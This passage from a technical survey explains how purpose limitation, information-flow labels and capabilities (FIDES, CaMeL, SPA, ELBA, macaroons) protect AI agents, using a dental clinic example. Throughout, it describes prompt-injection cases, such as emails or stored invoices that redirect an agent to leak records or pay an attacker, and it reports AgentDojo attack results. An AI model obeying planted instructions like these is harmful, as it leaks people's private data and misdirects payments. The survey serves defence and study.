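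The models in that experiment were small. With two patients, the model had 1,088 states, and one audit took between 1.3 and 27 seconds on a laptop of the time. With three patients, it had 16,250 states, and an audit took up to 70 minutes. By the same formula, a model with four patients would have 287,712 states. Computers are faster now, but an agent that handles free text and a dozen tools has far more possible states than any of these models.

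The 2012 paper also tested whether people use the word "purpose" in this way. The survey described a hospital that may share a patient's record with an outside specialist only for treatment, and 187 people gave usable answers. When a case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the case worker planned only to reduce costs but the treatment succeeded, 71% said the case worker had broken the rule and 24% said the case worker had obeyed it. The plan mattered more than the result for most people, though the scenarios mentioned plans, which may have prompted that answer. Each scenario also gave the case worker a single goal, so the survey offers no evidence about mixed purposes.

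### One message with two purposes

Suppose the agent texts a patient, "Your appointment is on Tuesday at ten, and tooth whitening is half price this month." Assume, again with an invented figure, that this raises attendance to 92%, just as a plain reminder does. If the model treats sending the text as one action, that action is optimal and non-redundant, because it is worth 0.12 and leaving it out would lose the improvement. An auditor would have to accept that someone planning only for appointments might have sent it. The text also fits a plan for marketing, but an auditor who investigates only actions that don't fit a plan for appointments would drop the case.

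The answer changes if the model treats writing the reminder and writing the offer as separate actions. The offer then adds nothing to attendance, so it is redundant and the auditor finds a breach. The auditor also finds a breach if the offer irritates patients and attendance reaches only 91%, because a plain reminder would have been better. The theory does not specify how finely to divide an action, although the auditor's finding in this example depends on it.

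Tschantz and colleagues considered a different test for mixed purposes, which asks whether the actor would have done the same thing without one of the purposes. In their example, a traveller from Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. The traveller prefers driving to flying but has no time to drive to both, so flies to both. If either event were cancelled, the traveller would drive to the other. By this test each flight served both events, which implies that the organisers of the lecture should also pay for the flight to New York. Tschantz and colleagues found that counterintuitive and left the problem open.

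Purposes are easier to separate when the actor settles one before considering the other. In their example, Yahoo! has promised not to contact children for marketing. It renames its games site for marketing reasons, then tells all its users, including children, the new address. They regard the notice as customer service because marketing played no part in the decision to send it. Similarly, if the clinic moved some check-ups to make room for whitening sessions, a text about the new time would be for arranging appointments.

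In *On Purpose and by Necessity*, Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt accept that software may be unable to tell an advertisement from a notice about a delivery. They propose a human step, such as having a manager approve the text before it goes out. A receptionist at the clinic could spot the whitening offer, but having someone read the messages removes part of the reason for using an agent.

### Procedures and changing permissions

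The same researchers identify a purpose with a business process, the series of steps an organisation takes to do something such as fill an order. *Purpose Control* (2011) also connects the purpose of data to an organisation's business model to detect misuse. De Masellis and colleagues turn the idea into rules that a monitor can check during the work. In their example, a company finds jobs for students. An employee interviews the student, who then decides whether to share academic transcripts. The employee may read them only after the student agrees, and the company then searches for jobs and proposes some.

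Before each step, the monitor checks that the company's rules entitle the employee to use the data, that the student has agreed to release it for this purpose, and that the process can still reach its end. The last check can be very slow. Even a single rule requiring different people for two steps makes the underlying problem NP-hard, which means that no generally fast method for solving it is known.

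At the clinic, uploading data to an advertising service is not a step in the procedure for appointments, so a monitor of this kind would refuse it. Case two, in which the agent adds a diagnosis to a note about an appointment, is harder because saving a note is a permitted step. The steps are in the correct order, and only the note's contents are wrong. A fixed procedure also limits an agent's freedom to choose its next step, and that freedom is often the reason for using an agent. Somebody must still decide which procedures belong to a purpose, and Tschantz and colleagues see their planning model as a way to do that.

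*A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming* (Montas, Gollamudi and colleagues, 2026) presents PurPL, an experimental programming language that puts purposes into the program itself. PurPL is based on typestate, in which a variable's type includes a state that operations can change. For example, a file's type can record whether the file is open or closed, so the type checker can reject a program that would read a closed file before anyone runs the program. In PurPL, the state is the set of purposes for which a piece of data may be used. The "grant" operation adds a purpose to the set and "revoke" removes one, so the order of operations matters. PurPL does not, however, prescribe a whole procedure, as De Masellis and colleagues do.

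In one example, a patient agrees to share their obesity status with a medical trial, but a programmer mistakenly passes on the patient's record of sexually transmitted disease. The type checker rejects the program because that record lacks the trial's purpose. When the trial ends, the program removes the purpose from the patient's data, and a later attempt to enrol the same patient fails. Purposes can also have states. For example, a trial can be suspended until it renews a certificate.

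Montas and colleagues have tried PurPL's type checker on only a handful of examples and have not yet proved that every program it accepts uses data only for the permitted purposes. PurPL also doesn't control who may grant a purpose, so a research institute could give itself permission to use a patient's data. At the clinic, whoever writes the upload tool could add one line that grants "advertising" to every phone number. Applying PurPL to agents is difficult too, because it checks code before the run, while the model chooses its tool calls and writes the text in them during the run.

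### Contextual integrity

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which it takes place. Five features describe the flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is passed. A patient who tells a dentist medical details in confidence follows the norms of health care, but the dentist would break those norms by passing the details to the patient's employer.

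This approach handles case two well. A diagnosis has moved from treatment records to marketing staff, who have no part in the patient's care. That is enough to make the flow a violation, without anyone having to determine the agent's intent. Case one is a violation because of the recipient, and the upload in case three is a violation because of both the recipient and the terms on which patients gave their numbers.

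The mixed text message is harder. As in a plain reminder, the clinic is the sender, the patient is both recipient and subject, and the information is an appointment time. But the clinic has also used the patient's number to deliver an offer. Only the terms can capture this difference, for instance if patients gave their numbers on the understanding that the clinic would use them for appointments. That term is itself a purpose restriction, so the clinic still needs a way to decide when a use is for appointments.

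### Whether information flow control can enforce a purpose

Montas and colleagues left IFC out of PurPL and argue that purpose and information flow are orthogonal, by which they mean that they are separate dimensions and that a system has to control both. Their argument has four premises:

1. IFC controls where data goes, and keeps confidential data from places with a lower level of protection.
2. Purpose limitation controls why someone uses the data.
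3. The same flow can serve different purposes, and IFC cannot tell these apart.
4. A use can serve an authorised purpose and still disclose data to someone who should not have it, so checking purposes cannot replace IFC.

An example from the PurPL paper shows why checking purposes is not enough. A program is not allowed to use a person's marital status for publication. It sets a publishable variable to true or false depending on whether the person is married, then publishes the variable. PurPL accepts this because the program never passes on the marital status itself, yet anyone who reads the variable learns whether the person is married. An IFC system that also tracks this kind of indirect flow would catch the leak.

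The third premise is more open to dispute, because an operator can write purposes into the labels. Tschantz and colleagues describe a method by Hayati and Abadi that does this in Jif, an extension of Java for IFC. Each input carries the purposes for which the program may use it, and each unit of code carries the purpose it serves. The program does not compile if data could flow to code with a different purpose. An operator can get a similar effect by giving each purpose its own sink, because IFC can restrict where data goes. If the clinic has one tool for reminders and another for advertising, an "appointments only" label can keep phone numbers out of the advertising tool.

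This encoding assumes that someone has correctly identified each tool's purpose and that this purpose never changes. Tschantz and colleagues object that labels on code don't account for the circumstances of an action. The physician's referral was for treatment after an unclear X-ray but not after a clear one, and a single label on "send record" must allow both or neither. The operator could create a separate label for each situation, but would have to work out in advance when a referral is justified, which is what the planning model is meant to determine.

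Whether the encoding works for the mixed message depends on the tool. If the reminder tool accepts only a date and a time and inserts them into fixed wording, the message cannot include a whitening offer. If the tool accepts free text, its "reminders" label may be false for any given message. The third premise therefore holds for labels that record only how confidential data is, and for tools that can serve more than one purpose. When each tool can do only one thing, IFC can enforce a purpose, but it cannot determine what a tool's purpose is.

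Tschantz, Datta and Wing's *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* describes an advertising network that has three advertisements and may not use a visitor's gender for marketing. The first advertisement has a reward of 9 if the visitor is a woman and 3 if the visitor is a man, the second has a reward of 7 for everyone, and the third has a reward of 3 for a woman and 9 for a man. A network that uses the visitor's gender would show the first to women and the third to men. If equal numbers of women and men visit, a network that plans as if it did not know the visitor's gender expects an average reward of 6 from the first or the third, so it chooses the second.

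They prove that any system that carries out a plan made in this way satisfies a form of noninterference, meaning that changing the gender in the database does not change the system's actions. A restriction on purpose therefore implies an information flow property. The connection is weaker in the other direction. Suppose the network shows women one version of the second advertisement and men another, and both versions are equally effective. This breaks noninterference, but the choice does nothing for marketing, so the network must be using gender for something else. A test of information flow would detect that gender made a difference, but identifying the purpose it served requires a model of that purpose.

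### When the actor is a language model

In the same paper, Tschantz and colleagues distinguish two definitions of compliance. Under the cognitive definition, the actor must have chosen its actions by planning for the permitted purpose without the forbidden information. Under the behaviourist definition, the actions need only be ones that such a planner could have taken. An auditor can test only the second, because nobody can observe a person's reasoning.

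A language model can output a reason for each tool call, but that reason is also generated text and may leave out or misstate what led to the call. In case one, the injected email could influence the explanation as well as the action. An operator who relied on the model's stated purpose would have the same problem as the scheme of Byun and colleagues, in which the person making a request also supplies the reason for it. Their scheme applies to employees, though, and an employer can discipline employees for lying.

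The planning method has its own difficulty, because it assumes that the actor plans well. Tschantz and colleagues admit that this standard is too high for people, who may honestly pursue the right purpose and still miss the best plan. Language models also take unnecessary steps, such as opening the same record twice, and a strict audit would report every one.

In case two, however, the strictness is useful. Under a rule of "only for appointments", the auditor doesn't have to find a hidden motive for including the diagnosis in the note, and there may not be one. Including the diagnosis doesn't help move the appointment, so it is redundant as long as the auditor's model treats it as a separate action. A rule of "not for marketing" would be harder to apply, because the agent was probably not planning for marketing, even though the marketing staff received the information.

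Software is also easier to test than a physician because an operator can run it again. Tschantz and colleagues suggest comparing how the advertising network treats women and men. The clinic could likewise give its agent the same request with a different diagnosis in the record and see whether the note changes. Because a model's output can vary between identical runs, the clinic would need to repeat the test many times. The results would show whether the diagnosis influenced the note, but not why.

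In case three, the agent's reasons hardly matter. Under the GDPR, the controller determines the purpose, and the clinic did so when it ordered the upload. A record of that order would be better evidence for an investigator than any explanation of how the model selected its tool calls.

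## Labels that follow data through an agent

A record of who ordered an upload helps an investigator afterwards, but to stop a tool call before it runs, a reference monitor has to know where the data in the call came from and who may receive it. Information flow control (IFC) supplies that information through labels. Research groups built several agents this way in 2025 and 2026, and Microsoft and GitHub have released early versions. The labels in these systems mostly record who may read a piece of data and whether it came from a trustworthy source, and they do not record what the data may be used for.

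### How labels combine

The mathematics dates from 1976. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, pointed out that most access control mechanisms govern immediate access to an object and ignore the paths that information can take afterwards. Her model gives every file, variable and user a security class and specifies which classes information may move between. In current notation, A ⊑ B means that information in class A may flow to a place in class B. The relation has to meet three conditions, which make it a partial order:

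- Information may always flow within its own class.
- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. Otherwise a program could do in two permitted steps what the rules forbid in one.
- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ A, then A and B are the same class, since keeping both would be redundant.

Some classes may have no order between them. For example, medical and financial records can both be sensitive without either being allowed to flow into the other's files.

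When a program combines data from classes A and B, the result belongs to their join, A ⊔ B, which is the least restrictive class to which both may flow. The join must be at least as restrictive as each input, because a program can copy a secret number by adding zero to it. But if both inputs may go somewhere, their combination may go there too. If there are finitely many classes, including a lowest one, these rules produce a lattice, in which any collection of labels has exactly one join. Software can therefore compute a single label for a document, however many sources went into it.

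Confidentiality labels for agents often list the people who may read the data. A shorter list is more restrictive, so the join of two lists is their intersection. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but may not see them yet. Once the agent has read both, the label on anything it writes is

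{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and it may not send the text to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, her label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the join would be {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could go out. Nobody is attacking Alex here, so the rule also guards against ordinary mistakes. It would equally stop a reply to Marco that left out the sales figures, because the label depends on what the agent has read. This is a small instance of label creep, the build-up of restrictions as data is combined.

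Integrity labels record how far to trust data. With two levels, the order is trusted ⊑ untrusted, and the only forbidden flow is from untrusted data to a place that requires trusted data. The join of the two levels is untrusted. A full label has a confidentiality part and an integrity part, and the system joins each part separately.

### Label tracking in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied this theory to the agent loop. Their system, FIDES, comes from Microsoft and keeps labels on messages, tool calls and tool results. Basic taint tracking adds these steps to the loop:

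1. The operator's instructions and the user's request normally start out as trusted and public.
2. The model's output receives the join of the labels of everything in the conversation so far, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the text influenced it.
3. If the output is a tool call, a policy check examines the labels on the call and its arguments. A call that fails the check does not run.
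4. The tool's result receives the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read.
5. Once the result is in the conversation, the software raises the conversation's label to match.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the trusted-action policy, an agent may make a tool call with consequences only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. Under the permitted-reader policy, the agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data.

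The permitted-reader policy stops data from reaching people outside the permitted set. This limits the harm from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it, since planted text can still make the agent act. The trusted-action policy on its own lets an agent send data to people outside that set, as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision. Security researchers call this robust declassification, and the reasoning is that a disclosure ordered in a trusted context is probably intentional. An operator can require both policies.

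In this basic version, the whole conversation becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads an email from a stranger, and the trusted-action policy blocks every consequential call after that. The clinic's agent reads email all day, so it would get very little done.

### Hidden variables and narrow questions

FIDES therefore keeps data with stricter labels out of the conversation. If part of a tool result has a stricter label than the conversation, the software stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still use the name in a tool call, and just before the call the software replaces it with the stored value, along with its label. For example, an agent asked to forward the three latest emails to a colleague can do so without the model receiving their text. The decision to send remains trusted although the message is not, and a policy can require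 a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted message text.

Some tasks need a model to read the hidden text. For these, FIDES adapts the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. FIDES sends the quarantined model a question and the relevant variables, then stores the answer in a new variable with a label at least as strict as the labels on those variables. An injected email can corrupt the resulting summary, but it can't cause a tool call.

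That is still not enough when the next step depends on what the email contains. Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The privileged model needs a yes or no to proceed, but reading the emails itself would make the conversation untrusted. Instead, it calls the quarantined model, which reads the emails and returns the answer. Constrained decoding limits the quarantined model's output to yes or no, so injected text can change the answer but cannot add an instruction to it.

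The label also records the answer's type. Costa and colleagues order types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. An operator can then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer, but not an untrusted paragraph, influence a calendar entry. At the clinic, a choice among eight free slots would carry at most three bits of information, since 2³ = 8. An attacker could still get the wrong slot booked, but that would do much less harm than the loss of a patient list.

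### Explicit secrecy and implicit flows

Labels follow data that a program copies or transforms, but they may not cover what someone can infer from the program's choices, as with the published variable that revealed whether a person was married. Denning called such leaks implicit flows, in contrast to explicit flows, in which a program transfers data or something derived from it. An implicit flow can occur even when the program skips the step that would change a variable. In her example, a program sets b to 0 if a is 0 and otherwise leaves b unchanged. If b started as another number, anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was 0.

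Suppose the clinic's agent has a tool that takes no arguments and orders a special disinfection of the treatment room from an outside cleaning firm. The agent opens a patient's record and calls the tool only if the record mentions an infectious disease. No words from the record leave the clinic, and the permitted-reader policy has no argument to check. But a firm that knows when the patient attended can infer something about the patient's health from whether an order arrives.

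FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which does not include protection against this. Costa and colleagues define explicit secrecy roughly as follows. Let g be the combined effect that the tool calls in one particular run have on stored data. If any two starting states, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their secrets and look identical to an outside observer, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also look identical to that observer.

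Explicit secrecy holds the sequence of calls fixed. In the run with a disinfection order, the effect is one order whatever else is in the record, and in the run without an order there is no effect. Each run therefore satisfies explicit secrecy, although the firm can tell which of them took place. The agent fails noninterference, which is stricter because it lets the secret change the sequence of calls as well and still requires that the observer see no difference.

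Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive for FIDES. To enforce it, the system would have to forbid almost every outwardly visible call once the agent had used a tool that might read secret data. The clinic's agent, for example, could not send an appointment reminder after opening a record.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give a stronger guarantee for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. A computer-checked proof establishes that every LLMbda program satisfies a form of noninterference, including programs in which the model writes and runs code. The theorem allows for the randomness of model output but doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. To remain useful, LLMbda lets a program handle sensitive text in a separate conversation and raise the trust level of data with an explicit command that an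 auditor can look for. Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the label tracking of other leading systems. FIDES deliberately leaves out implicit flows, while CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, misses some that pass through skipped steps or the software around its interpreter.

### Plans written from the request alone

CaMeL appeared in 2025 and goes further than FIDES in separating planning from data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it repairs a flaw in his dual-model pattern. The pattern prevents injected text from choosing the tools, but not from changing the values that go into them. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The privileged model writes a short program from this request alone:

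1. Fetch the last email.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from it.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

Text planted in the email cannot add a fourth step, because the program already exists when the email arrives, but it can make the quarantined model return a stranger's address. To guard against this, CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records how each value depends on others. The address came from an email that anyone could have written, so it is untrusted, and the rule for sending email may block an untrusted recipient or require the user's approval.

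The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each policy is a short piece of Python code that examines this information before a tool call and allows or refuses the call. CaMeL's name stands for "capabilities for machine learning", but its capabilities are metadata for policies to check, much like the labels in FIDES. In the older sense, a capability is a token that grants authority to whoever holds it, whereas holding a value in CaMeL grants no authority.

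CaMeL checks each policy when the program reaches the call, so a plan may fail near the end, after the agent has spent time and money on the earlier steps. *CaMeLoT*, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check of the whole plan before it starts. It turns the plan into a diagram of possible states and tests it against rules about order, such as requiring approval before a certain action. If the plan breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of the failing path and tries again. The check treats loops as if they might run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

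*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), another extension, preserves this metadata when one agent passes a value to another. If each agent enforces a policy on its own calls, the policy then covers the whole group. The experiments used a policy that imposed no restrictions, so they didn't test how well a restrictive policy works across several agents.

### Labels that last beyond one request

An agent with a memory can store harmful content and act on it later. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, then on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. If the planning model reads the stored invoice on Tuesday, it may follow the instruction. Even if the plan is correct, the agent may pay the attacker's account.

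SPA makes one plan for each request and checks it before any tool runs. Plans are written in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying a quarantined model, showing output to the user, choosing between two branches, and repeating steps for each item in a list. Because the language doesn't allow general computation, software can work out how data will move from the plan alone. The software carries a confidentiality label and an integrity label through every step and rejects the plan if any tool would receive data that is too sensitive or not trustworthy enough.

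This check covers implicit flows. If a branch depends on a patient's diagnosis, every step inside the branch inherits the diagnosis's label, even if the step doesn't use the diagnosis. SPA would therefore reject a plan that decides whether to call the cleaning firm based on a patient record, unless the firm's tool was allowed to receive data that sensitive. Fenton had earlier used the same inheritance rule in a theoretical computer that Denning described in 1976.

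After a successful run, SPA stores each result with its label and a description. On later requests, the planning model receives only the descriptions, which can show that Monday's invoice is available without including its contents. If the new plan retrieves the invoice, the value keeps its original label. The account number is therefore still untrusted on Tuesday, and a payment tool that requires trusted data would not accept it.

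If SPA rejects a plan, the request fails without a retry, because Girrens and Wang did not want the planner to keep revising an unsafe plan until one version passed. Nikolaou and colleagues allow retries, which seems defensible in their system because the feedback comes from the plan itself, before the agent has read any outside data.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark that places an agent in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. It pairs 97 ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals, which are planted as instructions in the data that tools return. The benchmark records how often the agent completes the user's task and how often the attacker succeeds.

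Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Without policy checks, GPT-4o in a basic agent loop carried out 152 attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all of them. The AgentDojo benchmark's automatic scoring still counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was a real breach. The researchers had labelled every field where the benchmark plants an attack as untrusted, but the operator of a real agent would not know in advance which fields those are.

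The basic loop with the same enforcement also stopped every attack, but FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. The GPT-4o figure appears to be in percentage points, since FIDES averaged about 50% across the four settings and the basic loop about 42%. The basic loop did better on travel tasks, completing 73% compared with 41% for FIDES. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so enforcement didn't lower the basic loop's completion rate, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables in FIDES.

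*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 user tasks, while SecureClaw's own system, which lets the model choose its tool calls one at a time, completed 59. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Their own agent, with enforcement always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

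Agents completed fewer user tasks with enforcement in every system that researchers measured both with and without it. The table gives the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System and test | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, all four settings, GPT-4o (2025) | 61% | 50% |
| CaMeL, Slack only, four 2026 models | 62–81% | 19–29% |
| ELBA, Slack only, four 2026 models | 67–86% | 38–48% |
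| SPA, all four settings, GPT-5.4 nano (2026) | 53% | 29% |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the models, tasks and policies differ. Part of the loss is also intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and a rule against acting on untrusted text must block this if the file is untrusted. By Costa and colleagues' count, more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to choose a later step based on what it has read, compared with 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks.

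The ELBA and CaMeL rows come from *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026). In ELBA, the model writes programs in Haskell, and a type checker rejects any program that could perform a forbidden kind of action. An existing library tracks labels while the program runs. Zhou and colleagues tested both systems with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 on the Slack tasks, which give 105 combinations of user task and attack. Every model resisted all 105 attacks in both systems, even with policy enforcement switched off. A year earlier, 60 attacks had succeeded in the same setting against GPT-4o in a basic loop.

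The comparison overstates the improvement in the models. Even without policies, CaMeL separates the planning model from untrusted text, and ELBA reads data through separate calls to a model, so neither result shows how the newer models would do in a basic loop. The attacks were also standard and did not adapt to the defence. Zhou and colleagues note that OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

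They therefore ran a harsher test, altering ELBA so that any planted text a model received replaced its instructions, as if every injection had worked perfectly. Without policies, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, after a manual review found that AgentDojo had wrongly scored 29 runs as successes. The agents again completed fewer user tasks with policies (between 40% and 48%) than without them (between 67% and 76%).

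AgentDojo's standard attacks may therefore no longer distinguish secure designs from insecure ones with recent models. The benchmark can still measure how much legitimate work a policy blocks and, with forced injections like these, whether enforcement holds when the model fails. It is of little use for testing purpose limitation, because it treats the user's request as legitimate and scores only whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. It has no case like that of a clinic misusing its own data, and it would probably not detect a diagnosis included unnecessarily in a note.

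Standard AgentDojo also clears the agent's memory after each task, so Girrens and Wang converted its tasks into sequences of two to five requests to test SPA's stored labels. With label checks, SPA retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with only 0.3% without the checks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of delayed injection, so the experiment is better evidence that SPA can reuse labelled data than that the labels were needed to keep it safe.

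### The Microsoft and GitHub releases

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), developers label their data sources and state what each tool accepts. The framework tracks the labels, checks each tool call before it runs, and allows it, blocks it or asks a person to approve it. By default, it hides untrusted results in variables and uses a quarantined model to process them.

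In this release, developers had to label each data source. The framework treated any unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so one forgotten label could let private data out. Once untrusted text entered the conversation, the rest of the run stayed untrusted unless the developer removed that text. Approval requests included only part of the reason for a refusal. The quarantined model could answer only one question at a time, with no follow-up.

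Microsoft also worked with GitHub, the code-hosting company it owns, on two related releases. GitHub's MCP server lets agents work with code repositories through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server can now label its results if the operator turns the feature on. It labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This scheme is simple to apply but rather coarse, because a private repository may contain text that someone copied from an untrustworthy source.

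GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, gained experimental support for these labels behind a feature flag. It keeps one label for the whole conversation and checks it before certain calls to GitHub. In Microsoft's example, a stranger posts an issue in a public repository asking for information from a private one. After the agent has read both, its context is labeled untrusted and private, and the policy stops it from posting to a public channel. At release, the feature covered only some GitHub tools and no other MCP servers, so it would not have protected an agent that also used email or a customer database.

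### The clinic cases under reader and trust labels

Assume the clinic labels incoming email as untrusted and lets only the patient, the dentists and the reception staff read a patient's record.

In case one, a planted instruction tells the agent to send records to a stranger. FIDES would normally hide the email's text from the planning model. If the model read the text anyway, the trusted-action policy would block the agent from sending anything afterwards, and the permitted-reader policy would separately block this message because the stranger isn't permitted to read the records. CaMeL and SPA would have fixed the plan before opening the email. Researchers designed these systems for this kind of attack, and the systems handle it well. The clinic would still need an exception for ordinary confirmations, since a new patient's address also arrives in an untrusted email. It could ask a receptionist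 to approve unfamiliar addresses.

Catching case two, in which the agent adds a diagnosis to an appointment note, depends on how detailed the reader labels are. The agent has read the treatment record, so the note inherits the record's permitted readers. The marketing staff can read appointment notes but are not permitted to read the record, so the permitted-reader policy blocks the agent from saving the note. If the only labels were "public" and "private", the check might miss the problem, because the treatment record and the shared notes would both count as private.

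The same policy would block a harmless note saying only that the appointment had moved to Thursday if the model had read the record first. To avoid this, the agent could keep the record in a variable and query a quarantined model for the treatment's length in minutes. The answer would inherit the record's label, but the clinic could write a rule that allows a number through but not free text.

The trusted-action policy doesn't help in case two if a receptionist passed on the patient's request, because then nothing in the conversation is untrusted. A Microsoft sample policy for posting to Teams channels has this gap. It allows any message from a trusted context and only checks the channel's members against the permitted readers when the context is untrusted. Under a similar rule, the clinic's agent could save the diagnosis where the marketing staff would see it.

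In case three, the clinic itself orders the agent to upload patients' phone numbers to an advertising service. The order is trusted because it comes from the user, so CaMeL or SPA would include the upload in the plan. Only the permitted-reader policy could block it, and only if the advertising account is not a permitted reader of the numbers. The clinic decides which accounts are permitted readers. It may already have added this one for the patients who signed up to hear about offers, and if it did so for all phone numbers at once, the upload passes every check.

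The clinic could do better by listing the advertising account as a reader only for the patients who signed up. The labels would then block uploads of everyone else's numbers, as long as the clinic didn't change the labels. As with single-purpose tools, this works only while the account has one use. If the account also sent appointment reminders, a list of readers could not distinguish reminders from advertising.

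## Capabilities that limit what an agent may do and for what

The labels in FIDES and CaMeL describe data but do not record which agent may act on it, under whose authority, or when that authority ends. This omission matters most when one agent delegates part of a task to another, but even a single agent usually has more authority than its current task needs. Capabilities, in the older sense of unforgeable tokens that each grant a specific authority, let an operator give out authority in smaller pieces.

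### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

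Every program had worked as intended. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler, which had authority from both the company and the customer but could not indicate which one it was using for each file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Checking file names inside the compiler would not have helped much, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories and the compiler's developers could not foresee every sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

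An agent that follows a planted instruction is also a confused deputy. In case one, the stranger supplies an address and the clinic supplies the permission to send email. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three toolkits for building agents to see whether they prevent this problem: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. (The "gates" in the title are lists of available tools, not tokens.) All three let a developer restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain, on its default settings, carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The call had the correct format, and nothing checked the account against a list of approved ones.

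Mellafe Zuvic's own monitor, ScopeGate, made that comparison and blocked the call. The operator has to write the list and keep it where the model cannot change it.

### Object capabilities and macaroons

Hardy's solution gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file and has each customer pass in a capability for the output file. A capability identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it, so the compiler would use the customer's capability when writing the customer's output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write to it.

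Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the program two file names. The program must be able to open any file the user might name, so it needs all of the user's access to files. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's shell opens the two files and passes the open connections to the program, which could do its job with no other access. Most agents work like cp, since the model writes an email address as text and the email tool can send to any address.

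In the object-capability model, a program consists of objects that can affect one another only by sending messages along references. A reference is a capability for the object it points to. An object may start with some references and gain others by creating objects or receiving references in messages. Miller and Shapiro summarise this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". An analyst can therefore follow the references to find an upper limit on what an untrusted object could ever reach.

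Capability holders can also give others more limited access than they have themselves. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use an object called Carol for a while. She gives Bob a reference to a forwarding object, which passes his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. A similar object could forward only read requests. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) lists the belief that capabilities cannot be revoked among three common misconceptions.

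Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission from authority. Bob may lack permission to open a file but still learn its contents if Alice reads it and sends him copies. Denying a helper agent access to patient records therefore gives little protection if the main agent pastes a record into the helper's instructions.

Macaroons apply attenuation to web services, where the parties run on different machines. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed them as credentials that carry a list of conditions, called caveats. Their security rests on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Someone who has only the message and the code can't work out the key. If the clinic's calendar service issued a macaroon to the agent, the process would be as follows:

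1. The service has a secret key K. It computes s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier) and gives the agent the identifier and s₀.
2. The agent wants a helper to see only Thursday's appointments. It computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "day = Thursday") and gives the helper the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but keeps s₀.
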